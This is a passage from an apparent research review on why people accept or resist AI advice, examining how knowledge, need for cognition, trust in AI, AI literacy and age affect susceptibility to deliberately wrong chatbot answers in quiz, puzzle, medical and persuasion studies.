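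This is hard to explain by stubbornness alone, because stubborn people should keep their wrong answers as well as their right ones. People who are sure of a right answer often know other things that fit with it, which may help them find the fault in a false argument. But the AI also used more calculations and far fewer false statements when it argued for the truth, so confident people who were wrong may have changed their minds because they heard a better case. The AI failed to stick to false answers in some conversations, but this doesn't explain the pattern, because the effect became slightly stronger when the researchers left those conversations out.

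The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, but its result is less certain. They randomly chose whether the final question was one the person had got right or wrong, and average confidence was about 90%. The AI succeeded 78% of the time when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing for a falsehood (p = .060). The difference was clearer for human advisors, at 65% against 33% (p = .001). Arguing for the truth probably helps AI too, but how much is uncertain.

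The advantage did not appear with bare hints, even among very confident people. We would expect this if background knowledge works mainly by helping people judge reasons. A study with only bare hints may therefore find that knowledge has no effect beyond that of confidence.

Self-rated expertise did not predict resistance in physics (p = .65) or logic (p = .92). In probability, people who rated themselves higher were slightly easier to persuade (p = .036), though one result like this among several tests could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that expertise may be less useful for resisting persuasion than a willingness to think carefully. Their data support only a weak conclusion about expertise, because the ratings were so weakly related to what people knew. Overall resistance is also the wrong outcome to measure if it includes resistance to true claims. An expert should reject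 more false claims than other people and accept more true ones, and these differences could cancel out.

### Professionals given wrong advice

Studies of doctors offer much larger differences in knowledge. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents, who are doctors still training in the specialty. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. They read 15 invented breast-imaging cases that ChatGPT wrote and two radiologists checked. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk. For every case, some residents saw an estimate that fitted the findings, and others saw one that was deliberately wrong by at least 33 percentage points. The table shows how often the residents recommended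 the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check-up.

| | Right AI estimate | Wrong AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The wrong estimates made the early residents' decisions much worse but barely affected those of the advanced residents. On cancerous cases, the early residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. In a regression that controlled for case type, advanced residents had about 91% lower odds of following a wrong estimate.

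But nobody answered without the AI, so we can't tell whether the advanced residents treated its advice differently or knew more answers, like Nora. A difference in knowledge alone comes close to fitting the data. Suppose that all residents keep an answer they know, follow the AI in 58% of the other cases and get the rest wrong. If early residents know 45% of the answers and advanced ones 89%, their accuracy will be 45% and 89% when the AI's estimate is wrong, as in the study. When the estimate is right, their accuracy will be 77% and 95%, compared with the actual 77% and 91%. The mismatch for the advanced residents is three or four decisions out of 75, so the two groups may have treated the advice in much the same way.

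*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a more gradual effect of experience. In that study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced group got 79.7% of mammograms right when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The middle group dropped from 81.3% to 24.8%, and the most experienced group from 82.3% to 45.5%. The three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, but they may not have known equally much, since anyone can get the right answer by accepting a correct suggestion.

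Experience seems to matter less among doctors who have finished their training. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 real cases to 101 American radiologists who averaged nearly 14 years of medical experience. Some worked alone, while others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis only, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The benefits of each format were broadly similar for radiologists with less than 12 years in the field and those with more, and for generalists and specialists.

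That comparison covers overall accuracy, and Spitzer and colleagues do not break down responses to wrong advice by experience. Radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 63% to 80% of the time when it came first in a list of five. They had not answered before seeing the advice, so some of them may have made the same mistake without it. The model also made different mistakes in the two formats. It got only four of the 20 cases wrong with step-by-step reasoning and put a wrong diagnosis first in seven of its lists, so the cases themselves may account for part of the difference between those rates.

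Other studies of doctors show that wrong advice can mislead professionals, but they don't show which professionals it misleads. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six cases. Those who could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that physicians began with 808 accurate diagnoses and did not abandon any of them after consulting a model. This would be strong evidence of resistance if the model had often contradicted them, but it may have usually been right in those cases, leaving little wrong advice to resist.

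### When a hint means something to the reader

Knowledge can also determine whether a hint has any effect. Jangra and Muresan (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, gave 41 people 30 science questions without answer options. The first ten came without hints. For each of the other 20, people could ask a language model for up to four hints, which were meant to guide them to the right answer without giving it away. These hints are clues rather than suggested answers, but people's comments on them are informative about familiarity.

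For a question about the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust, one hint was to think of metals used in foil and cans. It worked well because almost everyone knows what foil is made of. When people didn't recognise the words in a question, hints didn't help, and one participant saw no point in asking for any. Hints could also fail people who knew the subject well. One participant said that hints didn't help at all when the answer was on the tip of the tongue, because only the word was missing.

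This evidence comes mostly from comments, and all the hints were meant to be helpful. Jangra and Muresan found that people were more satisfied with hints on questions where they made more attempts, but the number of attempts is only a rough sign of familiarity. Still, a false hint might work in a similar way. The claim that Mercury moves fastest around the Sun may mean little to someone who knows nothing about planets, and an expert will see that it is irrelevant. It could be most convincing to a player who remembers learning about Mercury's speed and is pleased to recognise it. If so, players with moderate knowledge would be the most susceptible to reasoned hints, and a study that compared only beginners with experts could miss this. Susceptibility to bare hints, which require no background to understand, should decline more steadily as knowledge increases.

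### Does knowledge improve judgement or defend old beliefs?

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that knowledge helps people tell good reasons from bad ones but can also bias them towards what they already believe. The evidence so far is better for the first prediction. People who were confident and wrong yielded to the AI more often than people who were confident and right, and this difference disappeared when the AI gave no reasons. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues adopted the language model's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where it was right and they had been wrong, so they defended their wrong answers less often than their right ones.

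The same study suggests a limit to how much knowledge helps. Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one cited passage supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the passages at random, and physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more likely to see support. But the pattern fits the idea that careful readers are vulnerable to false hints whose faults they can't see, even in their own field.

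There is also some evidence of bias. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites research by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. The experienced radiologists may have been defending their existing beliefs, or they may have been following a sensible policy, since experts have good reason to set a stricter threshold for accepting advice, and a stricter threshold will exclude some correct advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which examines reliance on AI in pathology, says the wider literature on what makes people over-rely on automation is inconclusive.

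Most of these results show only that people who know an answer tend to keep it, which could happen even if both predictions were false. Well-informed people who start with a wrong answer and then get a true hint would provide a better test. None of these studies both identified such people with a separate test of the field and varied the quality of the reasons, so the evidence that well-informed people judge hints better remains indirect.

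## Measuring how willing people are to think

Someone who knows a lot about planets will still miss the flaw in a hint they don't bother to think about. In several experiments, language models misled people high in need for cognition somewhat less often than people low in it. It is harder to tell whether the high scorers were misled less often because they thought more about what the models wrote.

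### The questionnaires

Cacioppo and Petty's original questionnaire on need for cognition had 34 statements. In 1984 they and Chuan Feng Kao published a version with 18, which became the standard. People rate how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" and "Thinking is not my idea of fun" describe them. Agreeing raises the score on half of the statements and lowers it on the other half, so someone who agrees with everything scores in the middle.

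The 18-item version has a reliability of about 0.9. Experiments with AI often use fewer items to save time. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used six, including both examples above, and *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used five. Jones and colleagues used a three-item subscale of the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, a 30-item questionnaire that also covers traits such as self-control and attitudes towards advertising.

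The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much reliability a scale loses when researchers shorten it:

new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the old reliability and *k* is the new length divided by the old one. For an 18-item scale with a reliability of 0.9, the formula gives 0.75 for a six-item version, 0.71 for five items and 0.60 for three. It assumes that all items are equally good, so a short version made of the best ones may be more reliable than the formula suggests. The six questions in Many Labs 3 had a slightly lower reliability, 0.67. Jones and colleagues do not report a reliability for their three items.

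Another weakness of the three-item subscale is that agreeing with any of its statements lowers the score. One of them is "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much." People who tend to agree with whatever statement they read would appear low in need for cognition. They might also agree more readily with an AI advisor, whether or not they had thought about its arguments.

The timing of the questionnaire can also affect the answers. Jones and colleagues gave it after the main task, as did Shaw and Nave. People who have just struggled with several puzzles may be less inclined to say they enjoy hard problems. Giving the questionnaire before the task is safer, preferably a few days before, so that it doesn't prompt anyone to think harder about the hints.

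### Intelligence, reflection and effort

Shaw and Nave measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with 13 questions and a two-minute limit. They also measured need for cognition, trust in AI, and need for closure, which is a dislike of leaving questions unresolved. In their first study, the correlations among these four measures ranged from −0.19 to 0.18, so no two of them shared more than 4% of their variation. People who enjoyed thinking were not noticeably better at it, although measurement error in short tests also pushes correlations towards zero.

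The Cognitive Reflection Test measures willingness to think and ability together, without separating them. Its puzzles have tempting wrong answers, and the sourdough question is a version of one of them. To get day 9 instead of day 5, a person has to be willing to doubt their first thought and able to work out a better answer. Because the puzzles are well known, a high score can also mean that someone has seen them before.

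None of these measures shows how much a person thought about a particular hint. Someone who usually loves puzzles may be tired or bored on the day of the study. Researchers can record how long people spend on each hint, but a slow reader, a distracted one and a careful one can all take 30 seconds. It helps to compare each person's time on a hint with their time on others of the same length.

Another method is to ask people to list the thoughts they had while reading. Coders then count how many of those thoughts concern the reason given in the hint, and whether they support it or object to it. This comes closest to elaboration as Petty and Cacioppo define it, because it excludes thoughts that don't concern that reason, such as how clever AI has become. But people may think of new objections while writing the list, and those who enjoy thinking may write longer lists without having thought more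 beforehand. To keep the request from changing how people read later hints, researchers could collect thoughts from only some participants, or only after the last hint.

Checking behaviour is harder to fake. A study could attach a link to each hint and record who opens it before answering. The checking has to be optional. Nahar and colleagues required one group to run a web search for every answer, which shows how searching affects people but not who would have searched anyway. In conversations, researchers can count probing questions, such as requests for evidence. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues asked such questions in about half of their conversations. Conversation length seems less useful. Longer conversations were associated with slightly less persuasion in the second experiment (p = .049), but there was no detectable association in the third or fourth.

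### A chatbot that was sometimes wrong

Shaw and Nave ran the largest of these studies of need for cognition and AI advice. Their three experiments, with a small online replication of the first, cover 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Those with access to AI could consult the chatbot GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked before typing an answer. For each puzzle, the researchers randomly chose whether hidden instructions would make the chatbot give the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation either way.

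In Study 1, 121 people in a laboratory worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. People without it got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was faulty. These averages include puzzles on which people never opened the chat. They consulted the chatbot on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its faulty ones. Having the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

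Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. But the 79.8% rate of following overstates the chatbot's influence, because its faulty answers were the ones that puzzle-solvers tend to give anyway. People without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and a faulty chatbot raised that by about 14 percentage points, to 68.5%. If the chatbot affected only the 53% of trials on which people consulted it, consulting it raised the chance of a wrong answer by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). That is a large effect, but only about a third of the 79.8%.

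The study also can't show how closely people scrutinized the answers. Shaw and Nave count a trial as surrender whenever someone consulted a faulty chatbot and gave its answer. A person who read the explanation closely and found it convincing counts the same as one who copied the answer without reading anything else.

### Consulting the chatbot and following it

The table shows how the odds of three outcomes in Study 1 changed when a person scored one standard deviation higher on each trait. A value of 1 means no change. For fluid intelligence and trust, the figures for following answers refer to faulty answers.

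| Trait | Consulting the chatbot | Following it once consulted | Right answer when it was faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 0.65 (p = .019) | 0.74 (p = .410) | 1.86 (p = .002) |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (p = .062) | 0.23 (p < .001) | 1.96 (p < .001) |
| Trust in AI | 1.64 (p = .007) | 3.47 (p < .001) | 0.36 (p < .001) |

Among people who could consult a faulty chatbot while solving puzzles, those with a higher need for cognition did better, at least partly because they consulted it less. Someone who would otherwise have consulted it on half of the puzzles would consult it on about 39% if their need for cognition score were one standard deviation higher. Need for cognition made no significant difference to whether people followed the chatbot's answer once they had asked, but this estimate is very imprecise. For someone who would otherwise follow 80% of answers, it is compatible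 with anything from 59% to 86%.

This matters for studies of hints because a hint usually appears whether or not the person wants one. If need for cognition protects people mainly by keeping them from asking for help, it will protect them much less when the assistant gives an answer unprompted.

Trust in AI had the most consistent effects. In both Study 1 and Study 2, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot and followed its answers more often. But the trust questionnaire came last, as in the study by Danry and colleagues, so using the chatbot may have raised trust. People high in need for closure also followed the chatbot's answers more often (odds ratio 2.11, p = .036), though they did not consult it more.

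In Study 2, neither need for cognition (p = .161) nor fluid intelligence (p = .478) predicted following. That analysis combined correct and faulty answers, so opposite effects on the two could have cancelled out. The result is therefore not evidence against the elaboration likelihood model.

Shaw and Nave also report that people who used the chatbot at least twice in Study 2 scored lower on need for cognition than those who used it once or never (3.36 against 3.57). The p-value is below one in a billion, but the test has about 2,400 degrees of freedom and only 485 people took part, so Shaw and Nave seem to have counted each person once per puzzle. Counting each person only once would give a p-value of roughly .02, which fits better with the weak relationship in their main analysis (p = .101).

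### People who would have solved the puzzle anyway

People who enjoy thinking, or are good at it, probably solve more of these puzzles without help, so they may look resistant to bad advice for the same reason as Nora, the better-informed of the two invented quiz players. Suppose Nora solves 60% of such puzzles alone and Sam solves 35%. On half of the puzzles, both copy a faulty chatbot's wrong answers without trying to solve them. Nora will get 30% right and Sam 17.5%, so Nora's odds of a right answer are about twice Sam's, close to the 1.86 in the table for one standard deviation of need for cognition. The invented difference in skill is large, so skill may not explain the whole result, but it could explain a good part of it.

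A better measure is how much a person's accuracy depends on whether the chatbot is right. With a correct chatbot, Nora would get 80% right and Sam 67.5%, each 50 points higher than with a faulty one. Across all of Shaw and Nave's studies, the odds of a right answer were about 16 times higher with a correct chatbot than with a faulty one. That ratio was only 17% lower for people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition (p = .032), and 31% lower for people one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence. It was nearly three times as large for people one standard deviation higher in trust in AI.

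Even this comparison does not fully remove the effect of skill. Suppose that Nora and Sam try every puzzle themselves first and ask the chatbot only when they are stuck. Nora gets 60% right and Sam gets 35% with a faulty chatbot, and both get 100% with a correct one. The chatbot's quality therefore changes Nora's score by 40 points and Sam's by 65, although they follow the same policy.

The same problem affects another result from the pooled data. Among people who had consulted a faulty chatbot, those one standard deviation higher in need for cognition had less than half the odds of following it rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle (odds ratio 0.46). For fluid intelligence the ratio was 0.37. But the group that rejected the chatbot includes only people who solved the puzzle, so good puzzle solvers will be overrepresented in it even if they are no more suspicious of the chatbot.

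Researchers could reduce this problem by giving everyone separate puzzles without AI and comparing people who solve equally many. Results from the 121 people who worked alone in Study 1 could at least show how strongly each trait predicts unaided success, but Shaw and Nave's main text doesn't report this. Planet questions would have less of this problem, because people can't recall a fact they never learned, however hard they think.

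### Time pressure, money and feedback

Shaw and Nave also varied people's ability and motivation to think. In Study 2, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without AI, and by almost as much, from 51.9% to 38.9%, when the chatbot was available.

Under the elaboration likelihood model, we would expect people in a hurry to rely more on the chatbot, but they consulted it slightly less often than people without a time limit (49.9% of puzzles against 53.9%), perhaps because typing a question also takes time. They followed 67% of its correct answers, compared with 80% without a time limit, and about the same share of its faulty ones (72% against 75%). They may have been worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones, but the drop for correct answers was not significantly larger than the drop for faulty ones (p = .102). Some of the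 people who seemed to ignore correct advice may have run out of time.

In Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The next table shows how people who consulted the chatbot responded to it. The last two columns apply the signal detection formulas to these rates.

| | Followed correct answers | Followed faulty answers | d′ | Criterion |
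|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

People given the bonus and feedback became much better at telling correct answers from faulty ones and only a little more cautious overall. The elaboration likelihood model predicts this pattern when motivation rises. The result supports the theory more strongly than any of the results on need for cognition, because the researchers assigned the bonus and feedback at random.

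The cause of the improvement is still unclear. Nobody received the bonus without the feedback, and feedback alone would have taught people that the chatbot was often wrong. Accuracy on the puzzle without AI was also higher with the bonus and feedback (64.2%) than without them (42.4%), so many participants may have rejected faulty answers because they had already found the right one. The study ran online, and some people may have looked up answers to earn the bonus, although the instructions forbade it.

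Even with the bonus and feedback, the chatbot influenced people a lot. Those who used it at least twice were 84.8% accurate when it was right and 40.6% accurate when it was wrong.

### Need for cognition and persuasion by an AI advisor

Jones and colleagues found that need for cognition had a small protective effect in their first three experiments. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on it were 3.9 percentage points less likely to adopt an answer they had initially disagreed with (p = .005), and their confidence moved 3.6 points less towards that answer (p < .001). By comparison, the advisor's track record made a difference of 46 points in conversations with feedback.

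Need for cognition was one of ten subscales, so the researchers had ten chances to find a relationship. After they corrected for this, the result for confidence was still significant (p = .009) and the one for switching was just short of significance (p = .054). The difference between .054 and .05 means very little, and both results are in the same direction. None of the other nine subscales had a significant result after the correction. If a general tendency to agree with statements explained the whole result, we would expect similar results for the other subscales on which agreement indicates susceptibility. Two of these showed weaker relationships in the expected direction, so this tendency may explain part of the result.

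The analysis probably combines conversations with bare hints. In the third experiment, 217 of the 420 students received only bare hints. Jones and colleagues do not mention excluding them, and their appendix does not list the type of advice among the variables they controlled for. A person's questionnaire score is the same for every question in the experiment, so the degrees of freedom in a test of that score should be close to the number of people analysed. One such test has 612 degrees of freedom, but only 454 people across the three experiments had conversations, which implies that the analysis included the students with bare hints.

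If need for cognition made no difference to how students treated bare hints, which give no reasons, its effect in conversations would have to be about 5.8 points (3.9 × 671 / 454), larger than the 3.9-point average. If it also reduced acceptance of bare hints, the cause is probably something other than thinking about the advisor's reasons, such as a preference for working things out alone. Analysing the two groups separately would help distinguish these explanations.

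Jones and colleagues suggest that students low in need for cognition were less willing to make the effort to interpret and answer fluent arguments. That is plausible, but the result averages over true and false answers. Judging from the design, about 60% of the answers that contradicted students were false. Students high in need for cognition may have rejected more of the false answers and accepted more of the true ones, or been a little more stubborn about both.

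### Rating AI answers and judging when to use AI

Nahar and colleagues came closer to showing when need for cognition helps. They had 560 American adults rate the accuracy of nine answers from language models on a five-point scale. Three answers were genuine, three contained a minor hallucination (an error the model made up) and three contained a major one. They were mainly testing whether web search results help people notice such errors, and included need for cognition only as a control variable.

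People who scored higher on need for cognition gave lower ratings to answers with major hallucinations (p = .016), but scores had no detectable relationship with ratings of answers with minor hallucinations (p = .802) or genuine answers (p = .911). We would expect this if people who think more catch errors that are visible on reflection but miss subtle ones. However, need for cognition explained only about 1% of the variation in ratings even for major hallucinations. Nahar and colleagues also don't report whether its effect differed significantly between the three kinds of answer, and one significant result and two non-significant ones don't show that it did.

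People who scored high on need for cognition were more confident in their ratings of all three kinds of answer, including those they rated no more accurately than other people did. A study that asks people how good they are at spotting AI errors could therefore make the trait look more protective than it is.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, measured a related kind of confidence, people's confidence in deciding when to use a language model for health information. Some of the 500 participants received detailed information about the risks of language models, while others saw only a generic disclaimer. Everyone then viewed the same scripted health conversations and rated this confidence. The risk information lowered it most among people low in need for cognition (β = 0.23 for the interaction, p = .019).

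This result came from one of at least ten exploratory interaction tests, so it could easily be due to chance. Participants also answered the need-for-cognition questions after reading the risk information, which may have changed their answers. Nobody had to accept or reject an AI's answer, so the study can't show whether the people who lost confidence would have made worse decisions, and they may have been right to become less sure.

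### Why a lower average is not enough

None of these four studies tested the prediction that people high in need for cognition respond more to the quality of a hint's reasons. Shaw and Nave came closest, because anyone who works through one of their puzzles can find the fault in a wrong answer, so their correct answers probably came with better reasons than the faulty ones. But they varied the correctness of the answers and the quality of the reasons together, and they report the traits' effects on accuracy more fully than their effects on the acceptance of correct and faulty answers.

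The difference between those two outcomes is important. Let *H* be the share of correct answers a person follows after consulting the chatbot, and *F* the share of faulty ones. Suppose for simplicity that people who reject a correct answer always get the puzzle wrong, and that people who reject a faulty one always get it right. Their accuracy is then *H* with a correct chatbot and 1 − *F* with a faulty one, so

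difference in accuracy = *H* + *F* − 1

discrimination = *H* − *F*

A careful person who follows 90% of correct answers and 30% of faulty ones has the same 20-point difference in accuracy as a sceptic who follows 65% and 55%. But the careful person's discrimination is 60 points, while the sceptic's is 10. Either kind of person could produce the smaller difference in accuracy that Shaw and Nave found among people high in need for cognition, but only the careful one behaves as the elaboration likelihood model predicts.

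The same ambiguity applies to the 3.9 points that Jones and colleagues found. Comparing hints that give good reasons for an answer with hints that give poor reasons for the same answer would resolve it.

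## Measuring trust in AI, AI literacy and age

A study of hints should measure trust in AI, knowledge of AI and age, although the elaboration likelihood model doesn't single them out. Each could affect how much people think about a hint, or what they rely on when they don't. For example, two players who enjoy thinking equally and know equally little about planets can treat the same hint differently because only one of them believes that AI gets facts right.

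*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, the choice to act on advice. A person who trusts AI can treat the label "AI" as a cue, which should mainly lower their criterion for accepting hints.

AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and where they go wrong. It could supply some of the ability that the theory requires, but only indirectly. A player who knows that language models sometimes invent figures may still not know how fast Saturn spins.

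Age matters mainly as a proxy for factors such as knowledge, confidence, speed of thought and experience with AI tools. The 2024 quiz game study found no significant effect of age or education, but it had too few older players to rule out an effect of age.

### Older adults and a chatbot that disagrees

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) presented two moral dilemmas to 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. In the switch dilemma, pulling a switch makes a runaway trolley kill one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, saving the five means pushing a man off a bridge. Participants judged on a six-point scale whether each act was appropriate, and rated how confident they were and how difficult the judgement was. They then watched a video of ChatGPT writing a counterargument to their position, read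 the counterargument aloud and judged again.

In the switch dilemma, 39% of the older group and 23% of the younger group reversed their judgement. In the footbridge dilemma, 41% of the older group and 32% of the younger group did. Across both dilemmas, the age difference fell just short of significance (p = .08).

Doubt about one's own judgement predicted reversals better than attitudes to AI did. In the switch dilemma, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of reversing by 43% (p = .002), and each extra point of difficulty raised them by 44% (p = .04). The footbridge results were similar, although the effect of confidence was not quite significant (p = .06). General trust in AI and prior use of language models had no significant effect in either dilemma.

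The result for confidence may partly reflect how Tamura and colleagues counted reversals. They counted a reversal when a person's judgment crossed the middle of the scale. Unsure people had probably started close to the middle, so a small shift was enough. Some of them might also have changed their minds without any counterargument, but the study had no control group that judged twice without one.

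We learn very little from the result for prior use. It was nearly impossible to separate experience from age, because only nine of the older people had used a language model and only nine of the younger ones had not. In the switch dilemma, the estimate is compatible with prior use cutting the odds of reversal by more than half or quadrupling them.

The trust questionnaire included statements such as "AI generally produces correct results". A trolley dilemma has no correct result, so someone could agree with this and still ignore a chatbot's opinion on pushing a man off a bridge. A reversal on such a dilemma also doesn't show susceptibility to a false hint, because neither answer is false.

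### A literate user who follows the assistant

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports a study in which 407 people in the United Kingdom read about an invented city that was planning flood barriers. Experts had recommended a budget to cover the project's risks. Participants approved or rejected this budget, chatted with an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated, and decided again. Some assistants were warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, while others were neutral. Half of each kind also explained their points with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

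The neutral assistant without personalisation lowered confidence in the experts the most, by 11.5 points out of 100, compared with 4.0 for warmth alone, 4.4 for personalisation alone and 8.2 for both. Decisions hardly differed between the four versions. Of the people who had first approved the budget, 57% now rejected it, while 9.5% of those who had first rejected it now approved it.

As a measure of AI literacy, participants rated how familiar they were with seven terms, such as "hallucination" and "token". Those who claimed more familiarity were more likely to end up on the assistant's side (p = .008), the opposite of what we might expect. In the statistical model, one more point on the five-point scale would raise a 50% chance of rejecting the budget to about 59%. Yet these participants also rated the assistant as less honest and more biased.

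Yazan and colleagues suggest that people who considered themselves AI-literate may have overrated their ability to judge the advice, or may have followed it strategically without thinking highly of its source. People who know technical jargon may also be less inclined to defer to experts, with or without an assistant. A group that reconsidered the budget without chatting would have helped to test this. Self-rated literacy also had no detectable link with how much confidence people lost in the experts (p = .219), which is surprising if the assistant's argument had convinced those who rated themselves highly.

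### Training people by having them play a language model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried to change AI literacy as well as measure it. They randomly assigned 274 American adults to a video on the history of AI or to a tutorial of about 15 minutes where they played a language model in training. Players predicted the next word, imitated model answers and chose the replies that would earn the highest reward. Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one recommended hotels and steered people towards "featured" ones. Participants knew they would not pay real money.

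The tutorial cut the odds of successful persuasion by 42% (p = .045). It also raised self-rated AI literacy from 51.4 to 55.2 on a scale from 10 to 70. But neither literacy (p = .72) nor trust (p = .62) predicted who was persuaded, so the measured gain in literacy can't explain why the tutorial worked.

The questionnaire may not have measured the relevant skills. One item, for instance, was about whether people could select tools to program an AI, which has little to do with resisting a sales pitch. Two other items were more relevant because they covered whether people notice AI influencing their decisions and whether they can prevent it. The tutorial had no significant effect on either.

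The tutorial may also have worked as a warning about persuasion, because it covered emotional appeals and personalisation. It lowered success rates for both the charity and the chatbot with no cause, so people may have become more reluctant in general without getting better at telling good requests from bad ones. The evidence that training helps is weak. The p-value is close to .05, and *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) cites research by Aru and others in which a short literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT.

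### Why trust seemed to matter in one study and not in another

Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow a chatbot's faulty answers. The table compares that result with the newer ones, showing how the odds of following the AI change when trust is one standard deviation higher. All figures except Shaw and Nave's are rough conversions from the published estimates.

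| Study | Trust in what | When measured | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, faulty answers | AI | after the task | 3.5 (1.8 to 6.7) |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | this assistant's honesty | after the task | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.2) |
| Tamura and colleagues, switch | AI in general | after the task | 1.3 (0.8 to 2.0) |
| Tamura and colleagues, footbridge | AI in general | after the task | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.5) |
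| Fan and colleagues | AI systems' responses | before the task | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.6) |

The studies disagree less than one would think from their p-values. A 30% increase in the odds would be compatible with every row except the first. The size of the effect in Shaw and Nave's study needs explaining.

Trust in a particular assistant should predict acceptance of its hints better than trust in AI generally, and the flood experiment is consistent with this. Shaw and Nave's scale was worded to be about AI, but people who had just used a chatbot on several puzzles were probably thinking of that chatbot when they answered.

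The timing of the trust measurement probably contributed too. Trust can change within minutes. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, it fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups, even among people who had only watched the video. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first study rated their trust at the end and had received no feedback, so those who had followed faulty answers had no clear reason to trust the chatbot less. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Tamura and colleagues also measured trust at the end and found no significant effect.

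The most important difference may be that Shaw and Nave let people choose whether to consult the chatbot. Someone who trusts it may ask straight away and copy the answer, while a sceptic may solve the puzzle first, ask only to check, and then reject a faulty answer because they already have a better one. When a study collects everyone's own answer before showing everyone a hint, there are fewer ways for trust to affect the result. Participants had even less choice in Tamura and colleagues' study, where they had to read the counterargument aloud.

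Trust might still affect what people do after a hint they didn't ask for. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong, and recorded which websites they visited. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, including how much they trusted them. Some always checked and others never did. To find out how much choosing to get a hint matters, a researcher could measure trust several days ahead and randomly assign people to get hints automatically or on request.

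### Useful measures

A trust question for a quiz should be about the kind of advice participants will get, such as "If an AI assistant answered 100 questions like these, how many would it get right?" Participants should answer it before the first hint, preferably on an earlier day. Researchers can then compare the answer with the assistant's real accuracy to tell justified trust from excessive trust. They can also ask about this particular assistant after the last hint, but should treat those answers as a result of the study.

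Measuring AI literacy requires a test, because people judge their own literacy badly. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 Taiwanese teachers both a self-rating questionnaire and a test. The questionnaire used statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." The test asked, for example, which classroom task calls for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. Self-ratings and test scores correlated only weakly. Some teachers clearly overestimated themselves, and others underestimated themselves.

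This may explain the odd result in the flood experiment, if claiming to know the terms is partly a sign of confidence. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Tully, Longoni and Appel in which people who scored lower on objective tests were more receptive to AI. In *The Decision to Verify*, people with higher chatbot literacy were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. But knowing about temperature settings is of little use in judging a hint about planets. A literacy test for a study of hints should include questions on whether a confident tone means that an answer is right, or whether a model can make up a precise figure.

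Researchers should record age in years and include people in their forties and fifties, instead of comparing students with pensioners. They should also ask how often people use language models and for what, because a yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish someone who tried ChatGPT once from someone who uses it daily.

### What to adjust for

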